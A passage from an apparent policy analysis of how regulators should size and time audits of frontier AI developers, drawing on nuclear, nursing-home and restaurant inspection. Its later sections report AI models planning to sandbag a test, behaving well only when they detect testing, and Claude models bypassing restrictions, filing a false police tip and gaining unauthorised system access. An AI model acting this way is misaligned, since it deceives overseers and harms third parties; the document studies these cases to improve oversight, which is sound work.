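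This sampling arithmetic comes from quality control, where defects don't react to the inspector. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, keep quality control and random accidents separate from inspection games for that reason. The 3/n bound therefore suits accidental failures better than deliberate violations. A developer can comply through a hundred audits while it has little to gain from a violation, then commit one when a rival is about to release a better model.

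### Sampling inside a developer

There are perhaps 20 frontier developers, so a regulator that needs thousands of checks has to do most of them on items within the companies, such as training runs, logs, chips or safety tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of single components, experiments or modifications. If 25% of these would fail an audit, 17 audits over three months have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. For the same chance, a failure rate of 1% requires 459 audits, and a rate of 0.125% requires about 3,700.

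For rarer failures, the paper recommends relying on risk cues, such as automated signs that no human reviewed a piece of work. Suppose these cues pick out items that fail 2.5% of the time, 20 times the average rate. An auditor then needs about 120 checks for a 95% chance of finding a failure, instead of about 2,400 in a random sample. But finding no failures among the flagged items doesn't show that failures are rare among the rest, and a developer that knows the cues can avoid triggering them. The paper also recommends that auditors choose some items at random, or sample from every part of the organisation, to follow trends over time.

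Checks inside one company are often not independent. If a developer uses the same flawed procedure for every safety test, 2,400 clean tests could all have missed the same problem and provide little more evidence than one. But a single violation may leave traces on many items, which makes it much easier to find by sampling.

A large forbidden training run is the best example of a violation that leaves many traces, because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed inspecting a random sample of a company's chips for signs of such a run. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. For each snapshot from an inspected chip, the developer would present the matching record, and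 the developer and the inspector would check that following the recorded training procedure produces that snapshot.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the share that took part in the forbidden run and hardly depends on how many chips the company owns. If 5% took part, a random sample of 59 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% took part, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These figures assume that every participating chip saved a telltale snapshot. If only half of them did, the samples have to be about twice as large.

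The inspector also needs a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track chips from the factory on, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. He acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that the scheme would not cover small training runs. He presented the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved technical problems, including how to prove that a training record is genuine.

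*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, the auditing of machine unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of someone's personal data from a trained model. Detection is also probabilistic here, because an auditor can only test statistically whether a model still reflects a record, whereas it could look up whether a database still contains one. In the paper's analysis, the auditor runs several independent tests and declares a violation if any one fails. One result is that the auditor can sometimes inspect less when there are more deletion requests, because the company then unlearns less thoroughly, which makes its violation easier to detect.

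### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

Nuclear inspectors start by deciding what chance of missing a bomb's worth of material they will tolerate, and then work out how many items to check. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives this rule in its safeguards glossary:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of similar items in a group, such as containers of plutonium powder, and n is the number to check. β is the tolerated chance of missing the theft. D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to collect the target amount. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kg, roughly the quantity at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

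An inspector who checks n of N items misses any particular empty one with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all D empty ones with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

A 1982 IAEA manual applies it to a store of 360 containers that each hold 0.375 kg of plutonium. A thief would have to empty 8/0.375 = 21.3 of them. With β at 5%, the manual arrives at 48 checks. The current glossary first rounds 21.3 up to 22, which reduces the sample to 46:

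360 × (1 − 0.05^(1/22)) = 45.8

The rule slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, since an exact calculation gives 45. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the rule never adds more than three extra checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

Checking 46 of the 360 containers is enough only because the thief has to empty so many. The next table varies the number of items the thief needs. Its last column shows what happens if the loss L is a thousand times larger and the inspector cuts β by the same factor, from 5% to 0.005%, to keep the expected harm of an attempted theft constant.

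| Items the thief must empty (D) | Checks out of 360, β = 5% | Checks out of 360, β = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 | 360 |
| 2 | 280 | 358 |
| 5 | 163 | 311 |
| 22 | 46 | 131 |
| 100 | 11 | 34 |

When a violation has to involve many items, a loss a thousand times larger roughly triples the number the inspector needs to sample. The inspector has to check almost everything, even at the smaller loss, if the violation involves only one item. A forbidden training run spread over thousands of chips resembles the plutonium thefts, while a single skipped safety test before a release is the one-item case in the top row.

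The formula also assumes that checks never miss an empty container. If each check has only an 80% chance of detecting one, the sample needed when 22 containers are empty rises from 46 to 58. If the thief needs to empty only one container, checking all 360 still leaves a 20% chance of missing it. Repeating the same kind of check helps only if its errors are independent.

A thief could try to defeat the rule by taking a little from each of several groups. This makes detection in any one group less likely, but the thief must escape detection in every group, so the chances of escaping multiply. A thief who takes half of the target amount from each of two groups has about a 22% chance of escaping in each and about a 5% chance overall. The manual tries three ways of dividing 1,500 kg of uranium among seven groups at a fuel plant, and the thief's chance of escaping is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all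 three. It also solves the problem as a game in which the thief picks the best division and the inspector minimises the greatest chance of escape. The numbers of checks are almost the same, with 479 and 477 in the two largest groups instead of 470 and 475.

AI regulators could use this method for violations that have to be large, but they have no equivalent of the 8 kg target, because nobody has established how many unreviewed logs or shortened tests would cause a catastrophe. For chips, a limit on computing power could serve as the target amount, provided that smaller training runs are less dangerous.

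### When most alarms are false

So far, a check has never accused a developer that complied. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish two errors: a false alarm, in which the inspector accuses a party that behaved legally, and a missed detection. Suppose that an audit raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With the equilibrium violation rate of 0.00125 and a detection power of 0.8, the share of alarms that are real is

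(0.00125 × 0.8)/(0.00125 × 0.8 + 0.99875 × 0.05) = 0.0196

A thousand audits produce about 51 alarms, of which one is real and 50 are false. The IAEA generally chooses a much lower false-alarm rate, such as 1%, but even then only 9% of alarms would be real. At a rate of 0.1%, half would be real.

A larger possible loss makes violations rarer in equilibrium, so alarms become less believable. If L is 1,000,000 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, only about 1 alarm in 50,000 is real. An auditor with that record would struggle to persuade anyone, even its own staff, to halt a release.

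If the regulator fines a developer after every alarm, almost all the fines fall on developers that complied. This also weakens deterrence, because a developer that complies can still be fined. The deterrence threshold rises from 0.25 to b/((d − α)F) = 0.267, where α is the false-alarm rate. If courts refuse to uphold a fine that is 98% likely to be a mistake, the penalty is effectively zero and no audit rate deters the developer.

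Requiring a second or third independent audit to confirm an alarm removes most false alarms. This adds few audits because the regulator repeats only those that raised an alarm, about 5% of the total.

| Alarms required for a fine | Chance that an audited violator is fined | Chance that an audited complier is fined | Share of fines that are deserved | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 2% | 0.267 |
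| 2 | 64% | 0.25% | 24% | 0.314 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.0125% | 84% | 0.391 |

Each required confirmation also lets some violators escape, so the regulator has to audit more often. When L is catastrophic, the regulator should therefore investigate, and perhaps pause a release, after the first alarm, and require the confirmations only for fines. The confirmations must be independent. If an unusual but harmless way of keeping records caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause the next two as well.

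In the model by Lin and colleagues, the auditor declares a violation whenever any one of several tests fails. This rule catches more violators, but an auditor using ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly accuse 40% of companies that complied.

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that false alarms can also be expensive for both sides. If each false alarm costs 20 in delays and investigation, and the regulator counts that cost, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the average cost of an audit from 1 to 2. This roughly doubles the equilibrium violation rate.

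### Why audits of AI may miss so much

Measured detection power can be far below 0.8. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that looks for models with an unfair advantage on the public version of a benchmark, for example from seeing its questions during training. To measure the audit's detection power, the researchers planted advantages of known size in real results from two benchmarks. The audit flagged an advantage of 15 percentage points only 23% of the time on one benchmark and 34% on the other. It flagged a 20-point advantage 58% and 64% of the time.

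With a detection power of 0.23, the deterrence threshold in the running example would be 0.87. These figures describe one kind of statistical audit and shouldn't be applied to all the others. Few auditors publish comparable figures, and without them nobody can tell how strongly a clean report indicates that there was no failure.

Detection power can also be low because a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test after learning that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation might be a test of its ethics and answered correctly. One example can't show how common such reasoning is, but a model that recognises tests can pass them and still misbehave in real use.

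Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much this matters for the coding assistant with 1,000 tests and 10,000 real uses. They assume a misaligned model gains from each piece of insecure code it writes in real use, but gains nothing if a test catches it and the company cancels the release. If the model can't tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. The tests then catch it 63% of the time, and if it passes, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code in real use. Testing works fairly well in this case, and more tests would reduce the harm further.

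The result changes if some real tasks contain a sign that could never appear in a test, because the model can behave perfectly until it sees one. If 1% of real tasks contain such a sign, the model can write about 100 pieces of insecure code without any risk of failing a test. Adding tests makes no difference, and the 3/n bound describes only how the model behaves when it sees no sign. More realistic tests, or limits on what the model sees in real use, would help.

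A developer may know nothing about this behaviour. The failure is then accidental from the developer's point of view, but the model acts much like a strategic violator, and fining the developer can't deter the model. The auditor may also fail to recognise the harm when it occurs. Kovařík and colleagues add an option in which the model pursues its own aims in ways the auditor can't distinguish from good behaviour, so a misaligned model never has a reason to comply fully.

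Auditors of AI developers may also see only part of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks largely leave out companies' internal use of powerful models before release. Nuclear inspectors partly address such gaps by comparing a plant's list of items with its accounts and with reports to the agency before they draw a sample. AI auditors often have to rely on the developer to tell them which models, tests and logs exist.

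Suppose an auditor has access to 70% of a developer's records. If failures are spread evenly, overall detection power falls from 0.8 to 0.56, and checking more of the accessible records can partly make up for the loss. A developer that knows which records the auditor can't see will put its violations in the other 30%, where detection power is zero however many records the auditor checks.

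## Should the timing of audits be random?

Audits should come at random times if a developer could otherwise stop a violation just before the auditor arrives and leave no trace. If audits can find old violations, a known date deters them about as well, and regular audits find accidental failures sooner than random ones. How quickly the harm follows matters more for timing than the size of the catastrophic loss L.

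### Two schedules with the same number of audits

Two audit schedules can each average one audit a year. Under the first, the auditor comes in the last week of every year. Under the second, each week has a 1 in 52 chance of an audit, whatever happened in earlier weeks. In this example, the safety measure is a standing duty, such as monitoring how staff use an unreleased model. Skipping it saves the developer 10 a year, or about 0.19 a week. The penalty is still 50, and the detection power is still 0.8.

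If an audit can detect only a violation that is still going on, a developer that knows the audit date can skip the measure for 51 weeks, save 9.8, and comply in the week of the audit. Under the random schedule, a week of violation saves 0.19 but carries an average penalty of 40/52 = 0.77, so the developer complies all year. Random audits would still deter it if they came only once every four years on average, which is the usual threshold of 0.25, while the known annual audit costs four times as much and fails to deter it.

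Random timing loses this advantage if violations leave permanent records. A developer would then gain 10 from violating all year and face an average penalty of 40 when the auditor arrives. One audit every four years is enough on either schedule, since a violator gains about 40 before the audit and loses 40 when it happens. But permanent records also give a developer that has already violated less reason to comply afterwards, because the next audit will probably expose the old violation anyway.

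Many violations probably fall between these extremes. If a company keeps its logs for 13 weeks and knows the date of its annual audit, it can commit violations undetected in the first 39 weeks after each audit, because those logs will be gone by the next one.

### The developer's attitude to the date of punishment

The better schedule can also depend on whether a violation changes how long a project lasts. Suppose an agent is paid while assigned to a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work brings breakthroughs sooner, and shirking causes breakdowns. Every inspection reveals whether the agent has ever shirked, and an agent that fails one loses the project. The inspector commits to the cheapest schedule that keeps the agent working.

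In economic theory, evenly spaced inspections on known dates are cheapest if work speeds up breakthroughs more than it delays breakdowns, as it might for a start-up founder. If work mainly prevents breakdowns, as it does for a guard at a nuclear plant, it is cheapest to inspect at random times, at a constant average rate.

Whether the timing of audits should be random depends on the agent's attitude to risk over the date of punishment. An inspection after exactly one year has the same average date as a coin toss between an inspection almost at once and one after two years, but the agent may prefer one to the other. In the maintenance case below, the project has a 50% chance of breaking down each year if the agent shirks and never ends if the agent works. In the innovation case, the project has a 50% chance of a breakthrough each year if the agent works and never ends if the agent shirks.

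| | After one year | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintenance:** chance that a shirker is still there to be punished | 50% | 62.5% |
| **Maintenance:** chance that the inspector has to pay for inspecting a worker | 100% | 100% |
| **Innovation:** chance that a shirker is still there to be punished | 100% | 100% |
| **Innovation:** chance that the inspector has to pay for inspecting a worker | 50% | 62.5% |

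The coin toss gives 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%. In the maintenance case, it makes punishment more likely at no extra cost, but in the innovation case it costs the inspector more without punishing shirkers more often. A coin toss is still a poor schedule, because an agent that got past the early date would know it was safe for two years, whereas with a constant random rate it never learns that it is safe.

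Choosing between known and random inspection dates can make a large difference to the inspector's costs. Suppose the project is worth 40 to an agent that shirks and is never inspected, and 20 to one that works. A shirker discounts the future at a rate of 2 a year and a worker at 1 a year, because of both impatience and the chance that the project ends. Inspections then cost 2.41 in total on known dates and 2.00 on random ones. Swapping the two rates lowers the costs to 0.33 for known dates and 0.50 for random ones.

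On safety, a frontier developer looks more like the guard than the founder, because safety measures mainly prevent breakdowns. Skipping them may also bring a release forward, whereas shirking in the innovation case delays success. Both features favour random audits, but the effect is tiny if breakdowns are rare. If a violator has a 1% chance of disaster each year, the coin toss raises its chance of still being there to be punished from 99% to only 99.005%. L doesn't affect this calculation, because the developer cares only about when its own project ends.

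How evidence builds up and disappears probably matters more for AI. If shirking leaves evidence only gradually, a second inspection soon after the first will find little new, so the inspector should space inspections out. Known dates are then best unless shirking makes breakdowns much more likely, in which case the best schedule has a period without inspections, followed by random ones. Random inspections are also better if evidence disappears quickly once the agent returns to work, because the agent could otherwise clean up before a known date. For example, a developer could switch its monitoring back on a week before the audit.

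### Audits that also gather information

Regulators also audit to learn how safe a developer is, and for that purpose regular dates are better. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality switches between high and low, partly by chance and partly because of its effort. Inspections reveal its quality to the public. The firm pays no fines, but its profits depend on its reputation.

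If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because quality is unlikely to have changed soon after an inspection. If it mainly wants the firm to make an effort, inspecting at random at a constant rate is cheapest, because the firm then always has the same reason to keep quality up. When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues recommend a mixture. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" during which it is not inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool from which it picks at random.

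They suggest this explains why restaurants get surprise visits while US aircraft get certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Airlines have strong reasons of their own to keep aircraft safe, so finding faults matters more than catching cheats. Regulators probably can't assume the same of AI developers in a race.

For AI developers, the value of information is clearest when failures are accidental. The next table compares five schedules that each average one audit a year, assuming that an audit finds every existing fault.

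| Schedule | Average wait until an audit finds a new fault | Longest gap between audits | Share of time in which the developer knows it is safe from audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date every year | 6 months | 12 months | Nearly all |
| Random date in each calendar year | 7 months | Almost 24 months | Half |
| Six-month holiday, then a constant random rate | 7.5 months | No limit | Half |
| Constant random rate | 12 months | No limit | None |
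| Known date every 16 months, plus random audits at 0.25 a year | 7.2 months | 16 months | None |

Auditing at a constant random rate doubles the average wait between a new fault and the next audit, compared with evenly spaced audits. This is because it leaves some very long gaps, and a fault is more likely to appear in a long gap than in a short one. About one gap in seven lasts more than two years. Drawing a random date in each calendar year avoids most of the added wait, but a developer audited in March then knows it won't be audited again until at least January.

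The last schedule looks best for a regulator that worries about both violations and accidents. Its random audits alone reach the deterrence threshold of 0.25, so the developer never has a safe time to violate, and its audits on known dates limit how long an accidental fault can go unnoticed. A regulator that is unsure of the developer's gain would want more random audits, just as it would want a safety margin under commitment.

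### When the auditor has to find a violation quickly

Inspectors of arms control agreements often face a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines the critical time as the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. In the paper's games, the inspector makes an agreed number of inspections in a reference period, and the inspectee violates the agreement at most once. Inspections can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Inspections deter the inspectee if it expects to gain less from violating the agreement than from complying.

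The critical time for AI depends on the danger. A thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in hours or days, while a dangerous capability that the developer failed to test for might do no harm for months.

Suppose the developer pays the penalty only if an audit finds the violation within the critical time of w years. If audits come at random, averaging n a year, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−dnw). To deter the developer, this chance must be at least b/F = 0.2, so n must be at least about 0.28/w. Audits on known dates deter the developer only if they are no more than w years apart, because otherwise it could commit a violation just after one audit and the next would come too late for the penalty to apply.

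| Critical time | Random audits a year needed to deter | Audits a year on known dates needed to deter | Evenly spaced audits a year needed to find 75% of accidental failures in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.28 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 month | 3.3 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 week | 14.5 | 52 | 49 |
| 1 day | 102 | 365 | 342 |

Random timing cuts the number of audits needed for deterrence by almost three quarters in every row, but halving the critical time still doubles that number. With a critical time of a day, even random audits would have to happen about twice a week. No team of visiting specialists could do that at every developer, so the regulator would need automatic monitoring or inspectors stationed on site.

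Fewer audits are needed if the developer pays the full penalty for a violation that the auditor finds late. Random audits averaging one every four years can then deter violations however short the critical time is, as long as the evidence lasts. Such a penalty doesn't help with accidental failures, or with a developer that expects to be bankrupt by the time the auditor arrives.

Other harms have no sharp deadline and grow until someone stops them. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) uses the example of a plant that pollutes a river. The inspector has one surprise inspection during the year, and a perfect inspection always takes place at the end. The operator wants to pollute for as long as possible, and the inspector wants to minimize that time.

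No fixed date for the surprise inspection can be an equilibrium, because the operator would start polluting just after it. If the operator knows the date, the inspector's best choice is the middle of the year, which lets the operator pollute for six months, either before the inspection or after it. If both choose their dates at random and the inspection always detects ongoing pollution, the operator pollutes for 4.4 months on average. The inspector always comes in the first 7.6 months, because a later visit would prevent little pollution. If the inspection detects ongoing pollution with probability 0.8, the average is 5.4 months with random dates, compared with 6.7 if the inspector picks the best date and the operator knows it.

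In this game, the operator notices an inspection only if it raises an alarm. A false alarm therefore reveals that the only surprise inspection is over, and the operator starts polluting at once. This would be less of a problem for an auditor with more than one visit left.

Multiplying the harm per month, L, by a thousand doesn't change the inspector's best dates, because it multiplies the loss from every possible choice by the same factor. In this game, a larger L is a reason to pay for more inspections, but not to change the timing of a given number of them.

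### Nursing homes and restaurants

Inspections of US nursing homes are unannounced but easy to predict. Federal rules require an inspection at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. About three quarters of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, and a home is very unlikely to be inspected in the first 35 weeks.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, built a weekly index of each home's effort, mainly from daily payroll records for 2017 to 2019, and compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle. Effort stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might still return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection approached.

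Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. Gandhi and colleagues found no detectable change over the cycle in how long patients were expected to survive based on their health before admission, which is evidence against the explanation that homes admitted healthier patients at some times than at others. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also raised their effort sooner, which suggests that they were responding to the risk of inspection.

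Effort rose quickly with the first increases in the weekly risk of inspection, then levelled off as the risk rose further. A small constant risk should therefore produce more effort than the same total risk concentrated in a few weeks. Gandhi and colleagues used a model fitted to the data to estimate the effect of different schedules with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
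|---|---|---|
| Current, partly predictable | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant random rate | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |

In the last column, 100% would mean that the regulator always knew each home's quality exactly. Moving to random timing saves 92 more lives a year, about as many as 10% more inspections on the current schedule would save, and the regulator loses little information. In the first version of their paper, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) estimated that the benefit equaled that of 12% more inspections.

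The cycle in effort and survival is strong, direct evidence. The benefit of random timing is less certain because it comes from a simulation, and nobody observed the homes under a constant random rate. The benefit is also modest, since a regulator that couldn't arrange surprise visits could get the same result by paying for 10% more inspections.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* also finds that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection, and that nearly all of these responses disappear as soon as it is over. The ratings still show which homes are better than others, which is useful to a family choosing one. But a regulator facing a catastrophic loss needs to know whether a developer is safe enough, not just whether it is safer than its rivals.

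Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County show the effect a few hours' warning can have. Hotels, food courts and grocery stores there often contain several food businesses, and when an inspector visits more than one on the same day, the later ones can anticipate their inspections. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) used 9,545 inspections of 1,913 such businesses between October 2015 and March 2018. It compared each business's results on days when it was the only one inspected there with its results on days when several were.

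Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when a business was the only one inspected that day. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because on days with several inspections the first business gets no warning either. But an inspector with only one business to visit may look more carefully, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of surprise.

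If warning reduced the detection of violations by AI developers as much as it reduces the detection of the most serious food violations, a detection power of 0.8 would fall to 0.69 and the deterrence threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.29. The change is small because a kitchen can't fix everything with an hour's warning. A developer that knows the date weeks ahead has much more time to prepare, so the effect could be larger.

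### Companies that game the schedule

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that submits 12 reports on its own performance, one every six months. An auditor checks some of the reports against the truth. In the main tests, the company overstates its performance by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average number of reports before an audit detects the overstatement.

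| What the company does | One audit | Audit of every third report | Audit of four reports chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates every report | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Overstates only the reports that it knows no one will audit | Never detected | Never detected | Never detected |
| Overstates every report and bases it on a smaller sample | Never detected | Never detected | Never detected |

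The random schedule fails in the second row because the company learns in advance which reports the auditor has drawn. When the auditor kept the draw secret, it always caught the company. Detection took 1.3 reports on average if the company overstated everything, and 2.1 if it guessed the audit dates and reported honestly on those dates. A regulator can publicly commit to an audit rate, but it has to keep the dates secret.

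In another test, the auditor started with a few audits and checked every later report if it found a suspicious gap. This strategy also failed against a company that knew the dates of the first audits, because the company was honest on those dates and the auditor never became suspicious.

In the third row, the company cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100. This raises the auditor's margin for chance errors from 0.031 to 0.098, which is enough to hide an overstatement of 0.05. Auditing every report would not have helped, because this method of evasion doesn't depend on when audits happen. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases exposed the company at the first audit, though it would also flag honest companies that had few cases to report.

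These simulated companies follow fixed instructions, with no profits or penalties to weigh, and don't react when an audit catches them. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the benchmark therefore can't show how often real developers would cheat. Their results do show that an audit schedule can look random and still be useless.

### Annual audits and audits before a release

Developers can foresee the timing of an annual audit like the one Illinois will require. That is acceptable for violations that leave lasting evidence. If a developer skips a safety test that its framework requires before a March release, an auditor can still discover this in December. Predictable timing is much less suitable for standing duties, such as limiting access to a model's weights, that a developer can neglect for months and resume before the audit. In the running example, unannounced checks at a rate of 0.25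 a year would deter such neglect and raise the annual cost from 1 to 1.25.

An audit tied to a release can't surprise the developer, which chooses the release date, but it does come before the public can use the model. Audits on random dates rarely fall shortly before a release. If they average one a year, the chance that one falls in the 30 days before a given release is only 8%.

A regulator can get both advantages by auditing randomly chosen releases instead of auditing on random dates. A developer with a major release about every 110 days has roughly 3.3 a year. Auditing a random quarter of them just before release would take about 0.8 audits a year and meet the deterrence threshold for every release. The regulator should decide whether to audit a release only after the developer has finished its safety work on it. If the regulator announced its choices earlier, the developer could cut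 corners on the other releases, as the simulated company did when it knew the schedule.

Audits before release still miss what happens while a developer uses a powerful model internally, possibly for months. A stolen or misused model could do great harm in that time, so this period needs random checks or continuous monitoring.

An auditor that has to negotiate each visit gives the developer weeks of warning, so unannounced audits also require a standing right of access, which the developer accepts in advance, and staff who already have security clearance. Where that is impossible, the auditor can come on a known date and keep some surprise by not revealing beforehand which records it will ask to see.

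## When should a regulator stop adding random audits?

Once a regulator audits often enough to deter violations, more random audits are worthwhile only if accidental failures are common or harmful enough to justify auditing everyone. A regulator that already audits everyone has to improve its audits or turn to other measures.

Since threats don't deter accidental failures, audits reduce the harm from them only by finding them in time. If failures occur at rate ε and the developer complies otherwise, the regulator's expected loss is

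cq + (1 − dq)εL = εL + q(c − dεL)

Each increase in the audit rate q changes this loss by the same amount, so the best rate is always at one end of the range. The regulator should audit everyone if dεL is greater than c, and stay at the deterrence threshold if it is smaller. If ε is 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 periods, the regulator should audit everyone once L exceeds 12,500.

| Catastrophic loss L | Expected loss at q = 0.25 | At q = 0.60 | At q = 1 |
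|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 12,500 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 8.25 | 5.80 | 3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 80.25 | 52.60 | 21.00 |

Factories have a similar all-or-none rule, which the quality expert W. Edwards Deming described in *Out of the Crisis* and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. A manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above this ratio, and no parts if the share is below it. One television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, while a bad circuit cost $30 to repair, so the break-even share was 1 in 100. Only 15 circuits in 100,000 were defective, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store where a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500,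 an error rate of 1 in 1,000 was enough to justify checking everything.

The matching ratio for audits is c/(dL), which is 1 in 800 when L is 1,000 and 1 in 800,000 when L is 1,000,000. Deming's rule requires a known and stable failure rate, so "no inspection" still means checking enough parts to confirm that the rate hasn't changed. Nobody knows the failure rate ε for AI developers, and it may change with every new model. If ε could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the switch to full auditing could come anywhere from an L of 1,250 to an L of 1,250,000. Even when L is too low to justify full auditing, a regulator should therefore keep auditing, partly to learn about ε, although confirming that failures are rare takes thousands of clean checks.

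The rule also assumes that every audit costs the same. If good auditors are scarce, the last audits may cost much more than the first. Suppose auditing at rate q costs q² in total, so auditing everyone still costs 1. The best rate is then 0.4εL. If ε is 0.0001, the best rate is 0.40 when L is 10,000 and reaches 1 when L is 25,000. Rising costs therefore make the switch gradual, but only over a fairly narrow range of L.

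### Failures that nobody chose

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several accidental failures. The company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

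While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic gained nothing from the tip, so the threat of an audit would not have deterred this incident the way it deters a profitable violation.

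Penalties might still have some effect on ε, because a developer chooses how carefully to set up its tests. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and Anthropic is now fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to do such work early. But even a careful developer will have some failures, and the regulator then depends on detecting them.

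### What auditing everyone leaves behind

When L is 1,000,000, auditing everyone still leaves an expected uncaught harm of (1 − d)εL = 20, because each audit misses one failure in five. Raising detection power from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce that harm by 10. Since the ordinary audit costs 1, the regulator should be willing to pay up to 11 for the better one.

A second audit of every developer helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If both auditors use the same method and overlook the same faults, the second audit costs 1 and prevents no further harm. If their errors are independent, both miss a failure with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the uncaught harm falls to 4. The next table includes an intermediate case in which half of the failures that one audit misses would be missed by every audit of that kind.

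| Audits of each developer | Uncaught harm, same errors | Half of the misses shared | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 11.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

With independent errors, the third audit saves 3.2 and the fourth only 0.64, which is less than it costs, so the regulator should stop at three. If auditors share half of their misses, it should stop at two, and about half of the harm remains however many audits it adds. Even a much larger L would justify only a few more audits with independent errors, because each one divides the remaining harm by five. At an L of one billion, the regulator would want eight, but eight audits of the same company are unlikely to all have independent errors.

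Repeating a check does not reveal incidents in records that the check leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by the same partner. The tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set that its search for transcripts with possible internet access had missed, so scanning the original 141,000 again would not have revealed it. Anthropic noticed the missing set while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

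Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four, assuming that each appeared in only one transcript. Full checking makes more sense as checks become cheaper, because a lower c lowers the L at which the regulator should switch to it. However, if Claude tends to overlook some kinds of misbehaviour by Claude, using it to read every transcript won't help with those.

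### How more audits can encourage concealment

More frequent audits also give a developer that breaks the rules more reason to hide the evidence. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) found that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily best, because offenders spend resources on avoiding it. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* contrasts Malik's work with Becker's argument that a regulator should raise fines to the maximum and save money by inspecting less.

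Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, applies the idea to a firm that might accidentally release a pollutant. The firm chooses how much to spend on care, e, and how much concealment to buy, h, at a price w. It minimises

e + wh + π(e) × q × d(t, h) × F

Here π(e) is the chance of a release, which falls as the firm takes more care. Detection power d rises with inspection thoroughness t and falls with concealment.

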